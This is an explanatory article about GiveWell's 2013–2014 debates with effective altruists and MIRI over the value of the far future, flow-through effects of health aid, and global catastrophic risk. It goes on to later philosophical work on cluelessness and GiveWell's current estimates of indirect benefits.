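# GiveWell's views on the far future, flow-through effects and global catastrophic risks, 2013–2014

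## What was GiveWell, and why was it asked about the far future?

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that researches charities and recommends a few to donors. In 2013 and 2014 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained, in blog posts and published conversations, how he weighed people who may live in the distant future against people alive today. He accepted that most of the good a donor does may reach people who are not yet born, but he did not think donors should therefore put preventing human extinction ahead of malaria nets. He thought the arguments about distant events rested on a lot of guesswork, and that helping people now might itself be a good way to improve the far future. He did think global catastrophes were a promising subject for philanthropy, and GiveWell was already looking into them. Karnofsky stated this position most fully in GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future*,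 published in July 2014.

### GiveWell and its donors

GiveWell grew out of the efforts of eight friends in the finance industry to work out, in their spare time, where to give. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, they found little public information on what charities did or whether it worked, and the private foundations they asked for help refused to share what they knew. In 2007 two of the eight, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs to work on the project full time, with $300,000 raised from former coworkers.

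GiveWell's founders built it for people like themselves. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that later grew out of GiveWell, describes the intended donor on its *About Us* page as someone who wants to give, has little time to research the options and looks for charities with strong evidence behind them. GiveWell could not tell in advance how much money its readers would give, so it also needed charities that could make good use of almost any amount. Few charities met both requirements, and most of them worked in global health. Early in 2012, GiveWell's top-ranked charity was the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for insecticide-treated bednets.

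GiveWell was a small organisation. It tracked just over $1 million in donations to its top charities in 2009 and just over $1.5 million in 2010 (GiveWell, 2011). GiveWell reported having three full-time analysts besides its two founders in a run of early 2012 blog posts that includes *Philanthropy's success stories*.

### GiveWell Labs

In September 2011, *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2011) introduced a new arm of GiveWell's research that would consider any giving opportunity, in any field and of any form. Labs would take up about a quarter of GiveWell's research time, and donors had committed at least $1 million to the opportunities it chose.

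A few days later Karnofsky (2011), in *Why GiveWell Labs?*, gave his reasons. Most of the money GiveWell influenced came from a few large donors, and people who give more than a million dollars a year generally want to pay for whole projects, which the existing list of charities did not offer. He also thought that the choice of field could be a donor's most important decision, and that a newcomer has no way of knowing which field is best. He had been wrong about this himself when, some years earlier, he named education in the United States as his preferred cause. By 2013 it was not on his list.

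GiveWell soon began working with two large donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They had started a foundation called Good Ventures and meant to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes. Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. In *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, Karnofsky (2012) announced that the two organisations would "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped, with one list of priorities and one process for funding requests. They remained separate organisations, and each kept control of its own money. GiveWell, which had recently steered $1.5 million a year, was now advising a couple who, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, might eventually give away billions.

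Labs required GiveWell to compare things that have no obvious common measure. Two health charities can be compared, roughly, by what each spends to prevent a death. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) gives a harder example, comparing handing out bednets in sub-Saharan Africa with paying for research on risky responses to climate change. Karnofsky had at first imagined judging projects one at a time. By 2013 he had decided that a philanthropist should choose whole causes first and then hire specialists in them, which meant ranking causes while still knowing little about any of them. In a phone discussion that August, published as *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), he said he was interested in factory farming, scientific research and bednets, and had trouble imagining a comparison that would convince him that one of them was best.

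Time is a large part of the difficulty. A bednet protects a child this year. Research, or the prevention of a disaster, may pay off mainly for people born much later, so anyone who ranks these causes is already taking some view of what the later people are worth. (GiveWell renamed Labs the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. It became a separate organisation in 2017 and is now called Coefficient Giving.)

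### Expected value and the two kinds of risk

Expected value is one of three terms used throughout the debate. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning the only prize, $200, has an expected value of $2. The same calculation works for disasters. If an event that would kill seven billion people has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in a given year, its expected toll is 7,000 deaths a year, even though in almost every year it kills nobody. GiveWell reasoned this way in its short overview of such risks, saying that a major pandemic or a nuclear war may be fairly unlikely and still carry substantial expected harm.

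In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014) defined a global catastrophic risk (GCR) for GiveWell as one bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse. The definition covers outcomes from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to the end of industrial civilisation or human extinction. In *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks*, Karnofsky (2013) had given an example well short of extinction, in which climate change raises sea levels and displaces unprecedented numbers of people.

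Most people use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction, such as a pandemic that leaves no survivors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it more broadly, to include anything that would permanently keep humanity far below its potential. On his definition, permanent technological and economic stagnation would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

The double meaning caused confusion in January 2014, when Karnofsky met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Karnofsky initially took "existential risk" to mean something that would wipe out the human race more or less at once, while Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser used the term in Bostrom's sense. The summary in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) attributes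 much of the first nine pages of the transcript to this confusion. Yudkowsky had only just discovered that he should have been searching for "global catastrophic risk" to find Karnofsky's views.

Karnofsky explained why he preferred the broader term in the full transcript, *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014). He described a curve of living standards that stays flat for most of history and then shoots upward. He argued that because nobody knows why the rise began, nobody can be confident that it would start again after a collapse, so an event that knocks humanity off the curve should be about as frightening as extinction. Yudkowsky answered that an event with a 90% chance of cutting off the long-run future is ninety times as bad, in that respect, as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky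 agreed with the arithmetic but said the estimates involved so much guesswork that he did not expect to find differences that large. This objection does not imply that the distinction is meaningless, and it would fail for any risk where even a rough estimate put the chance of extinction far above the rest.

### The challenge from readers

GiveWell had followers in two overlapping communities that cared about questions about the far future. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their giving, their careers or both. LessWrong is an online forum that grew up around the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. Readers from both asked Karnofsky how he could care about future generations and still recommend malaria nets. They argued that if future people count, and there may be vastly more of them than people alive now, a tiny improvement in humanity's long-run prospects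 might matter more than all the deaths a donor could prevent today. Many of them cited Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste", which bases this argument on the enormous populations that space colonisation would allow.

MIRI was often the charity they had in mind. In May 2011, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky questioned one of its supporters, Jaan Tallinn, about it by phone. The notes of the call, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), begin with Karnofsky asking whether the institute had produced any specific papers or tools that would help make artificial intelligence safe. Tallinn said that he knew little about its research output, and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem.

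After the January 2014 meeting, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser continued the argument by email, where Karnofsky wrote a mock dialogue to show how these exchanges had felt to him in about 2009. In the dialogue, GiveWell announces that it has found ways to save lives, and a LessWrong reader replies that he ignores its advice because he thinks future people have value. Karnofsky, baffled, says that he thinks so too, but knows nothing about existential risk. The reader then demands a probability that humanity will colonise the stars and a figure for the value of doing so. Any answer would be taken to mean that Karnofsky does not care about future people, that he puts the chance of space colonisation absurdly low, or that he believes bednets are the best route to the stars. This leaves the fictional Karnofsky "in the mood for some tight-lipped ambiguity".

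Karnofsky wrote both parts and described the LessWrong character as a hybrid of several people. Yudkowsky did not fully recognise the character. When Karnofsky said that LessWrong readers had pressed him about asteroid risk, Yudkowsky replied that he could not think who had been talking about asteroids.

### What GiveWell had said, and what it had not

GiveWell had published part of an answer in the spring of 2013, when Karnofsky's *Deep value judgments and worldview characteristics* set out the values of the staff who had the final say over its research. They held that human lives have equal intrinsic value regardless of nationality or ethnicity, and they rejected the idea that giving begins at home. They judged actions by their consequences and aimed to do as much good as possible in expected value, even at some risk of doing none. They cared most about reducing suffering and tragic death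 and giving people more control over their lives. They gave animals less weight than humans but had not settled how much less. When a reader asked how many animals Karnofsky would condemn to a factory farm to spare one person malaria, he replied that he could imagine his answer in a year being "less than 1", "More than a billion" or anything in between.

These values came with two beliefs about how the world works. The first was that impressive claims about charities usually shrink under scrutiny, and that the most impressive shrink the most. The second was confidence in economic development and in what Karnofsky called general human empowerment, his broad term for gains in wealth, health, knowledge and options that let people solve more problems. He expected such gains to be good for humanity's future by default, so he did not think a donor necessarily had to choose between improving lives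 in the short term and in the long term.

The statement left open the question that mattered most to Karnofsky's LessWrong critics. Staff disagreed about whether creating a new life is good, and about whether lives that would otherwise never exist should count like lives saved. Karnofsky did tell a commenter that future lives are not intrinsically worth less than present ones. But a person can hold that view and still doubt that bringing a trillion extra people into existence is like saving a trillion lives. The argument from vast future populations depends on the two being roughly equivalent.

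Karnofsky conceded in the 2014 emails that GiveWell had been "somewhat tight-lipped and ambiguous" about the value of the far future, so the complaint that it was evasive had some substance. He denied that public relations had anything to do with it, at least in his own case. He had found it hard to convey his state of mind in the probabilities his questioners used. He had no idea how likely humanity was to colonise the stars. He was not prepared to call the chance one in ten billion, but he did not accept that this obliged him to act on some higher number. He was describing what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which a person cannot honestly assign a probability. He added that he had sometimes tried too hard to translate his thoughts into his questioners' terms, and may have exaggerated what he believed about the effect of bednets on the far future.

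He had given a different explanation in the August 2013 phone discussion, where he said that GiveWell had avoided questions about very long-run effects because it doubted the answers would ever be firm enough to change what it investigated next, so the questions belonged at the end of the process. The two explanations are compatible, but the earlier one describes a choice about how to spend staff time, so difficulty in expressing himself was evidently not the only reason.

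In the emails, Karnofsky also clarified his claim about AMF. If a good dentist who knew nothing about Africa wanted to spend a week helping Africa as much as possible, he said, he would probably tell the dentist to spend it working as a dentist. Similarly, a busy financial analyst with $10,000 to donate should give to something he has good reason to believe works. Yudkowsky had thought Karnofsky was saying that the best charity for saving lives now was also the best one for the distant future. He found the dentist version "vastly more reasonable" and asked Karnofsky to distinguish the two claims in public. Karnofsky replied that the most useful thing he could do was write a post about the far future, which became the July 2014 post.

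### The main texts

Most of the argument is in eight texts from 2013 and 2014. In some of them, Karnofsky does not speak for all of GiveWell, and several include other speakers.

- 15 May 2013: GiveWell's *Flow-through effects*, on benefits that pass from the people helped directly to others. Karnofsky writes mostly as "we", for GiveWell, and marks one passage as his own view.
- 23 May 2013: Karnofsky's list of possible global catastrophic risks, mostly in the first person. He continued the argument on 18 July in a follow-up, Karnofsky (2013), in *Empowerment and Catastrophic Risk*.
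- 19 August 2013: the phone discussion. Karnofsky explains GiveWell's plans and notes where his staff disagree with him. The others are Robert Wiblin of Giving What We Can, Nick Beckstead of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, Carl Shulman of MIRI, and Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley.
- 16 January 2014: the meeting with MIRI. Karnofsky wrote the summary, and Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky edited it.
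- Early 2014: the emails between Karnofsky and colleagues, in a heavily edited version. Karnofsky speaks for himself when he explains his reticence.
- 10 June 2014: the post on sequence and cluster thinking, in which Karnofsky explains GiveWell's style of reasoning to a small part of its audience.
- June 2014: GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014), by Alexander Berger of GiveWell's staff. "We" means GiveWell and Good Ventures together, but the ranking of risks is Berger's own, and Karnofsky adds a note disagreeing with him about artificial intelligence.
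- 3 July 2014: the post on the moral value of the far future. Karnofsky speaks for himself and adds that most of the staff would accept most of it.

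## How could helping poor people today help the far future?

GiveWell argued in its May 2013 post on flow-through effects that people who become healthier and richer go on to solve other problems, and that the people they help do the same. Karnofsky conceded that the term "flow-through effects" wasn't ideal. When a reader pointed out that economists already speak of positive externalities, he replied that he also meant things like economic growth that compounds over time, which isn't an externality.

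### The argument of the May 2013 post

GiveWell started from the observation that life has improved by nearly every measure since the Industrial Revolution. In the developing world, incomes have risen and infant mortality has fallen. People in rich countries also live longer, report being happier, feed their children better and have more education and civil rights than people in poor ones. Many of the harms people feared from technology had also been limited. American emissions of sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain, spiked in the mid-twentieth century and then fell to much lower levels. By 2013, automation had not caused the mass unemployment that people kept predicting.

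GiveWell acknowledged that solving such problems had often required regulation and campaigning, but it thought richer societies were better at both, noting that environmental and civil rights movements were stronger in the developed world. It also expected further growth to reduce the risk of global catastrophe at least as much as to raise it, a view Karnofsky defended separately. GiveWell admitted that it had done much less empirical research on these questions than it would have liked.

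Karnofsky explained how one improvement leads to others with an idea he called broad market efficiency. As people get richer, learn more about what others are doing and gain more options, they take on problems that they previously couldn't work on or that had seemed less pressing. The name seems to come from finance, where traders in an efficient market quickly take up any bargain. He gave GiveWell as an example. Other people's work had given its founders the wealth and security to start it, the education and tools to do the research, and the technology to find an audience, and had solved problems that the founders might otherwise have worked on.

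If this is right, a large part of the good a donor does may be indirect. A child who avoids malaria grows up to contribute something, which helps other people contribute, and the total could conceivably far exceed the direct benefit of the bednet. GiveWell took this as another reason not to read cost-effectiveness estimates literally. It also concluded that helping people who are well placed to help others is particularly valuable, compared with relieving the suffering of people who are not. This does not obviously favour the poorest people in the world. Nick Beckstead, who later joined the August phone discussion, gave a partial answer in the comments. He said that the people who contribute most to general human empowerment are often the hardest to help, so the empowerment a donor gets for a given effort varies less than the immediate good does.

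The post's second conclusion was that funding one cause may be the best way to help another. For example, paying for bednets might conceivably be the best way to advance women's education, or paying for women's education the best way to fight malaria. Even donors who are sure which problem matters most therefore have to ask where the good opportunities are. Beckstead doubted that this would come up often. He thought bednets were unlikely to do more to reduce asteroid risk than a random handful of proposals from people worried about asteroids. He found the claim more plausible for a goal as broad as making the future go well, and Karnofsky agreed that it depends on how broadly one defines the problem.

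### Problem X and Problem Y

Beckstead's main objection was that flow-through effects do not make the size of a problem less important. GiveWell had suggested that these effects were a reason to put more weight on tractability (how much progress a donor can make) and on room for more funding. But if solving one problem does ten times as much direct good as solving another, Beckstead would expect it to do about ten times as much indirect good as well, so the comparison between them would not change. His crude formula for the promise of a cause multiplies its tractability, room for more funding and size. Flow-through effects add a fourth factor, the amount of indirect good per unit of direct good, which matters if one group of beneficiaries is better placed than another to help others.

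Karnofsky replied with an invented example. A donor has a 10% chance of solving Problem X, which would save 1,000 lives, and a 0.1% chance of solving Problem Y, which would save a million. Counting only direct effects, Y is ten times better, with 1,000 expected lives saved against 100. Karnofsky then assumed that each person saved has a 1% chance of tackling whichever problem remains, with the same odds of success as the donor. If X is solved, about ten of the 1,000 people saved work on Y, and together they have about a 1% chance of solving it. That chance is worth 10,000 expected lives, so Karnofsky concluded that X was now about ten times better than Y.

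His figure seems to leave out the 10% chance of solving X. The ten people survive to work on Y only if the donor succeeds. Nobody in the comments raised this, but including that 10% chance changes the result considerably.

| | Work on X | Work on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the donor succeeds | 10% | 0.1% |
| Lives saved directly by success | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Further lives expected from the survivors' work | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
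| Total expected lives | about 1,100 | about 1,001 |

Working on X is still better, but only by a tenth. Karnofsky wanted to show that the problem a person is best placed to solve can be the better choice however much more important the other one is, and on these numbers that is just about true. Working on X gives a 0.1% chance (10% of 1%) that the survivors will solve Y, the same as the chance of solving Y directly, so X keeps its small lead even if Y is much larger. But this depends on the two chances being equal. If each survivor has a 0.9% chance of taking up the remaining problem, X and Y come out level, and with a larger Y, working on Y would be better.

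Beckstead called the example an edge case for a different reason. In the example, solving Y would save a million people, and about 10,000 of them would then work on X, each with a 10% chance of solving it. That is enough to solve X a thousand times over, and almost all of the effort is wasted because the example has no third problem for them to work on. The real world has other problems, so in general he expected indirect effects to be roughly proportional to direct ones. After further thought, he allowed that the example might apply where success is all or nothing and would change the world.

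Karnofsky accepted that it applied only to such cases, and said this had not occurred to him when he posted it. Beckstead then suggested that Karnofsky's real intuition might be about comparative advantage: people who do what they are best placed to do may have larger indirect effects. Karnofsky said this was what he was trying to get at. This claim is more modest than his original one and, as Beckstead noted, not quite the same as giving less weight to the size of a problem.

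### Are the indirect benefits large?

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments on GiveWell's post that indirect effects could exceed direct ones. He listed four concerns about the argument, in increasing order of importance.

1. Wealth goes together with other good things, but the correlation does not show that it causes them. Ord was fairly sure that it partly does, though from general experience rather than from this evidence.
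2. Extra income does less for people the more they already have. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, each doubling of income adds the same amount, so even exponential growth brings only steady gains.
3. Attempts to raise growth in poor countries had been the great failure in the history of aid, while attempts to improve health had succeeded massively.
4. Even if growth does all the good GiveWell hoped for, the effect might be tiny next to the direct benefits. World output was about $70 trillion a year, which Ord took to imply a total stock of value of something like $1,400 trillion. Because of diminishing returns, even doubling that would fall well short of doubling well-being, so adding to general wealth could be an expensive way to improve lives.

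Karnofsky agreed about diminishing returns and said he had meant development and empowerment in a broad sense, not just money. He thought the evidence on aid was inconclusive, since countries with more obstacles to growth tend to attract more aid. He agreed that the evidence for health programmes was stronger, which was one reason he preferred them. He guessed that better health was about as likely to lead to growth as higher incomes were to lead to better health.

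He conceded the most on the fourth point. He said that a dollar given to an effective health charity in the developing world did more good than a dollar added to income per person in a developing country, which did far more good than a dollar added to income per person in the United States. He meant the post to show only that such comparisons are "muddier" than they first appear. Ord's objection still stands, because GiveWell had given reasons to think that the indirect benefits were positive but had not estimated how large they were.

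### Should GiveWell have studied the next thousand years?

Paul Christiano opened the August 2013 phone discussion by saying that very little was known about the long-run effects of reducing poverty or speeding up technology, although these effects seemed very important for choosing causes. Another caller suggested that if GiveWell did more work on AMF, it should stop refining its estimate of deaths prevented per dollar and instead study how lower infant mortality affects a country over 50, 100 or 1,000 years.

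Karnofsky said in the *Flow Through Effects Conversation* that the suggestion was valid and that some of his staff leaned the same way. But he wanted to leave work on very long-run effects until last, because he did not expect GiveWell to learn as much from each hour of it as from a first look at a new cause. A first look took about twenty hours, including two or three conversations with experts, and reliably taught the staff something, such as whether the cause was already crowded with other philanthropists. He did give an example of evidence that had changed his priorities a great deal, a comparison of aid in rich and poor countries, but it had taken travel and many conversations, as well as calculations, to convince him.

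Carl Shulman showed how much the answer depends on which outcome one measures. Total world income matters if the aim is more research, because spending on developing drugs or better computer chips grows with the economy. Happiness probably rises with the logarithm of income, so the same amount of extra income does more for the poor. Peace and good political institutions seem to go with income per person. India and Pakistan are large enough to afford nuclear weapons despite considerable poverty and instability, which might be a reason to concentrate on improving institutions in big, influential countries. A donor could also measure population. Shulman thought there were at least a dozen plausible measures, and that an intervention that does spectacularly well on one often does badly on another, which is partly why it isn't already widely adopted.

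GiveWell's staff had been having the same argument about total income versus its logarithm. Karnofsky expected that donors would ultimately have to make their own judgement call.

The choice of measure directly affects how bednets are valued. If parents have fewer children when more children survive, saving a child may add little to the population. One caller pointed out that some people in the field thought this effect was large enough to shrink the population. This matters to anyone who counts total income or total happiness. Karnofsky said that GiveWell had done a lot of internal work on the question but had found the studies very problematic and had never fully written up the work. He agreed that the work would be worth doing if GiveWell's main aim were to compare its three top charities as well as possible, but at the time its aim was to explore new causes.

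Robert Wiblin proposed that half a dozen people outside GiveWell spend a couple of years studying long-run effects and publish whatever they found. He thought they would more likely than not reach few concrete recommendations, but that the possible gain was large. Karnofsky said he would love to see someone else do it. His priorities made sense for a small staff with many causes to explore, but they left GiveWell relying on a belief about long-run effects that it had decided not to investigate further for the time being.

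### Animals and unforeseen benefits

A caller said that many people in Oxford thought work on animal welfare did more good than fighting poverty in the short run. They gave it lower priority because, unlike helping poor people, it doesn't empower anyone who will shape the next century. Karnofsky agreed with the reasoning and expected to end up favouring causes with larger flow-through effects, but he would not rule out work on factory farming. He said that people who do something unusually well often produce good results that nobody foresaw, and he thought this had happened even in entertainment and sports analysis. If factory farming offered an outstanding opportunity, most of the case for its flow-through effects was "just stuff I haven't thought of yet", which he acknowledged might sound somewhat crazy.

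In the July 2014 post on the far future, Karnofsky wrote that he would probably be far more interested in animal welfare if he cared less about future generations. Jacy Anthis replied in the comments that the far future may contain vast numbers of sentient beings who are not human, including farmed animals and perhaps sentient machines. Campaigns that change attitudes to animals now could affect how people treat all of them, and Anthis expected the indirect effects to be at least as large as those of fighting poverty. Anthis also thought these effects were unlikely to be harmful, but could easily imagine technology and growth harming future individuals. Karnofsky agreed in principle, but thought that empowering humans could lead to other benefits in more ways than changing attitudes to animals could.

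Brian Tomasik made a related point under the same post. He wrote that what matters is how good the far future is, so getting there sooner helps only if it makes that future better. Faster progress in civilian technology clearly improves the next few decades, but the claim that it also improves the distant future is more controversial and needs more argument. Karnofsky said he agreed.

### Cluelessness

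Philosophers have since developed this worry into a general objection, known as the problem of cluelessness. If the unforeseen effects of an action are much larger than the foreseen ones, and nobody can tell whether they are good or bad, then nobody can tell whether the action is good. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) argues that this problem casts doubt on many of the rankings that effective altruists have proposed.

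*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) works through an example of Mogensen's in which a donor chooses between AMF and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. AMF looks far better at first. But saving lives may increase the population, which could speed up technological progress or use up resources. In the paper's invented numbers, saving a child is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. The future is worth 50 if resources last and −100 if they run out. The chance that they run out is 30% if the donor chooses Make-A-Wish, but could be anything from 30% to 80% if the donor chooses AMF. Make-A-Wish then has an expected value of 6, while AMF's lies somewhere between −60 and 15. Because that range is wide enough to include values both above and below 6, the donor cannot say which is better.

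The historical evidence in GiveWell's post partly addresses this doubt, because it gives a reason to expect that empowering people does more good than harm. But the evidence covers about two centuries, and the doubt is about a much longer period, which may be quite different.

Kollin and colleagues propose that donors "bracket", or set aside, the effects they are clueless about and base their decision on the rest. In one version, the donor ignores each beneficiary for whom the better option is unclear. In the version they prefer, the donor looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the better option is clear. They think both versions favour near-term help. This would justify bednets, but for a different reason from Karnofsky's. The donor would count the benefit to the child, and perhaps the child's later earnings, but leave out the distant benefits counted in the flow-through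 argument.

The latest replies come from an essay competition on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, which drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). Elliott Thornley won by arguing that donors can still rule out any action that isn't best on at least one reasonable set of probabilities, because some random mixture of other actions beats it on all of them. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, objected that an action that passes this test may be best on one set of probabilities and terrible on another.

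Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, argued that preferences should come in degrees, so that one set of probabilities that ranks the options differently does not override all the others. One of his proposals compares the midpoints of the ranges. This wouldn't necessarily favor AMF, whose midpoint in the invented example above is −22.5, compared with 6 for Make-A-Wish. Clifton doubted that anyone could define the edges of such ranges clearly enough to use them.

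The other second-place essay defended the version of bracketing that considers each person separately. It moved one judge, Anthony DiGiovanni, somewhat towards that view. But he noted that donating to AMF seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and he doubted that bracketing would settle what to do. The judges could also award up to $50,000 to an entry that changed their minds significantly, but they awarded none of it. All three judges had written papers on the cluelessness side of the debate, so their decision is weak evidence about whether the replies succeed.

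### What GiveWell counts now

GiveWell now estimates some indirect effects, mostly ones that appear within the lifetime of the people it helps. The largest is the extra income that children earn as adults if they avoid disease, which makes up 20–32% of the estimated benefits of GiveWell's top charities, according to its *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (December 2025). GiveWell estimates this effect for malaria and adjusts it for other programmes. According to Rethink Priorities' *Research in Brief*, the malaria figure had relied on two studies from 2010, and in 2023 GiveWell commissioned a review of the evidence for its assumption that each childhood case of malaria lowers adult income by 1%.

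Other indirect effects are closer to the direct ones. Preventing malaria also prevents deaths that records attribute to other causes, so GiveWell usually adds 75% to the malaria deaths averted by nets. In Lagos it cut the addition to about 40%, because the larger figure implied that malaria was behind nearly every death. It also estimates that vaccines prevent 10–25% more deaths by reducing the spread of disease, on top of those averted directly. It had previously thought it might be missing a much larger effect. GiveWell has also looked for harmful side effects, and in 2024 it commissioned Rethink Priorities to find out whether people were fishing with spare bednets and depleting fish stocks.

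Benefits to the wider economy are the part of this work closest to the flow-through effects GiveWell discussed in 2013. GiveWell compares every programme with a benchmark, the value of giving cash to very poor people. The benchmark counts only the recipients' own extra consumption, not any wider benefit to their community (GiveWell, 2026). As of May 2026, a programme had to do at least six times as much good per dollar as the benchmark to qualify for funding. GiveWell still warns readers not to take its estimates literally.

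GiveWell now includes spillovers, meaning effects on people who did not receive the money, when it assesses actual cash programmes. It has not yet examined in depth whether it treats spillovers from health programmes in the same way, so a comparison between bednets and cash could be skewed. GiveWell's *How We’re Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026) includes plans to study how cash transfers affect local prices and wages, as part of a two-year test of whether to fund more programmes that raise incomes.

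## Why did a vast possible future not settle where to give?

Karnofsky thought bednets might help later generations through flow-through effects. Many of his LessWrong critics considered this irrelevant because of the numbers in Bostrom's essay.

### Bostrom's argument

In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by estimating how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If each star supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, so each second's delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If the people were computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

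Bostrom drew a moral conclusion from these numbers by assuming that the lives would be worth living, that their value adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived. He thought somewhat weaker versions of the last two assumptions would be enough.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should make technology safer rather than speed it up. For standard utilitarians, he reduced the whole of ethics to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of space settlement by years or decades at most, so the chance of settling space at all matters far more than the date. He considered a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk worth more than avoiding a ten-million-year delay, because one per cent of a billion years is ten million years.

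The conclusion is weaker for anyone who thinks that only people who exist, or will exist anyway, matter. On that view, extinction is bad mainly because the people alive at the time would each lose about 40 years of life, on Bostrom's estimate. That would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, unless some people now alive could survive long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies.

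### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky wrote in the July 2014 post that he saw no obvious flaw in this argument and gave it some weight. But it relied on specific predictions about the distant future that, as far as he could tell, were based on little except speculation. He did not consider it robust, meaning likely to hold up given more information and better reasoning, so he would not let it dominate his decisions.

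He also denied that accepting the argument committed a donor to working directly on catastrophes. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes permanent stagnation, so GiveWell thought "Minimize existential risk!" could cover almost any contribution to general human empowerment. That reading is a little too broad, because reaching a good future sooner counts for almost nothing in Bostrom's argument. Empowerment counts only if it makes that future more likely or prevents it from falling far short of its potential.

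At the January 2014 meeting, Karnofsky had also objected that Bostrom never asks whether a risk is neglected, and that extra money may achieve little on a huge problem that is already well funded (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014). Yudkowsky replied, "I endorse your objection," and said there must be some level of spending on existential risk beyond which the next dollar would do more good at AMF. He and Muehlhauser were confident that spending on the risks they cared about was still well short of that level, and Karnofsky's preliminary guess was that they were right.

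Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people had misread Bostrom. Karnofsky complained that the essay had no caveats. Yudkowsky checked it over lunch and found nothing incorrect, but he could see why everyone might now wish for a line saying that charities devoted to existential risk are not necessarily the best way to reduce it. Both readings have some basis, because Bostrom tells standard utilitarians in his abstract to "focus all their efforts" on making eventual colonisation more likely, but leaves open how they should do so.

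### A rotavirus charity and a space charity

Karnofsky had explained how he handles arguments like this in the June 2014 post on two styles of thinking. Sequence thinking means deciding by one chain of best guesses. Cluster thinking means weighing several separate perspectives and limiting how much any uncertain one can count. His example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does basic research to improve the odds of space colonisation.

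A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar, then reduces both estimates to allow for doubts. GiveWell's invented discounts reduce the space charity's estimate by much more than the other's.

| Reason for the discount | Rotavirus charity | Space charity |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate may be wrong | 50% | 95% |
| The organisation may be weak | 50% | 75% |
| Experts seem to prefer the other charity | none | 80% |
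| Charities of this type have a worse record | none | 95% |
| Share of the original estimate left | 25% | 0.0125% |

The space charity keeps a share of its original estimate 2,000 times smaller than the rotavirus charity does, but it still comes out ahead if that estimate was more than 2,000 times larger, as it easily could be with populations like Bostrom's. Suppose that the rotavirus charity saves a life for $4,000 before the discounts, and that the space charity spends $1 million to raise the chance of 10²³ future lives by one in a quadrillion. That is 100 million expected lives, at a cent each. After the discounts, a life costs $16,000 at the rotavirus charity and $80 at the space charity. The result depends on the guess of one in a quadrillion, an effect nobody could distinguish from no effect at all.

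A cluster thinker considers the same facts but does not multiply them together. The space charity's enormous estimate counts as one uncertain point in its favour. Under what Karnofsky called "sandboxing", a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. The rotavirus charity has a good and fairly reliable estimate, a stronger organisation, expert support and a better track record, so the cluster thinker chooses it without having to decide how likely space colonisation is.

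Karnofsky gave several reasons to expect better decisions from this method. A long argument fails if one step is badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, depends on ten propositions, each of which he thought 50–80% likely. If the true probability of one of them is one in 100,000, his estimate of the overall probability is at least 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky also noted that good forecasting systems combine several models, and that if one model differed from the others by a factor of ten billion, the most likely explanation would be a coding error. He added that a drunk person who thinks of a clever argument for jumping off something high should not trust it, however large the promised benefit.

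### The cost of limiting big numbers

As long as an argument's premises are uncertain, the limit holds back a true argument about an enormous danger as much as a false one. Karnofsky acknowledged that this had happened to him. He had at first resisted the case for giving in poor countries rather than rich ones, the case for letting workers move more freely between countries, and some effective altruists' views on which global catastrophic risks were most worrying, because all three looked to him like naive chains of logic. He later decided that people had researched them much more thoroughly than he had realised.

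He proposed reducing the uncertainty, either by investigating the premises or by finding independent arguments for the same conclusion. He also recommended sequence thinking for generating ideas, and thought the world needed more of it. This approach to uncertainty works for a question like the cost-effectiveness of foreign aid, but is less reassuring for a disaster that has never happened, because the best evidence may arrive too late to be useful.

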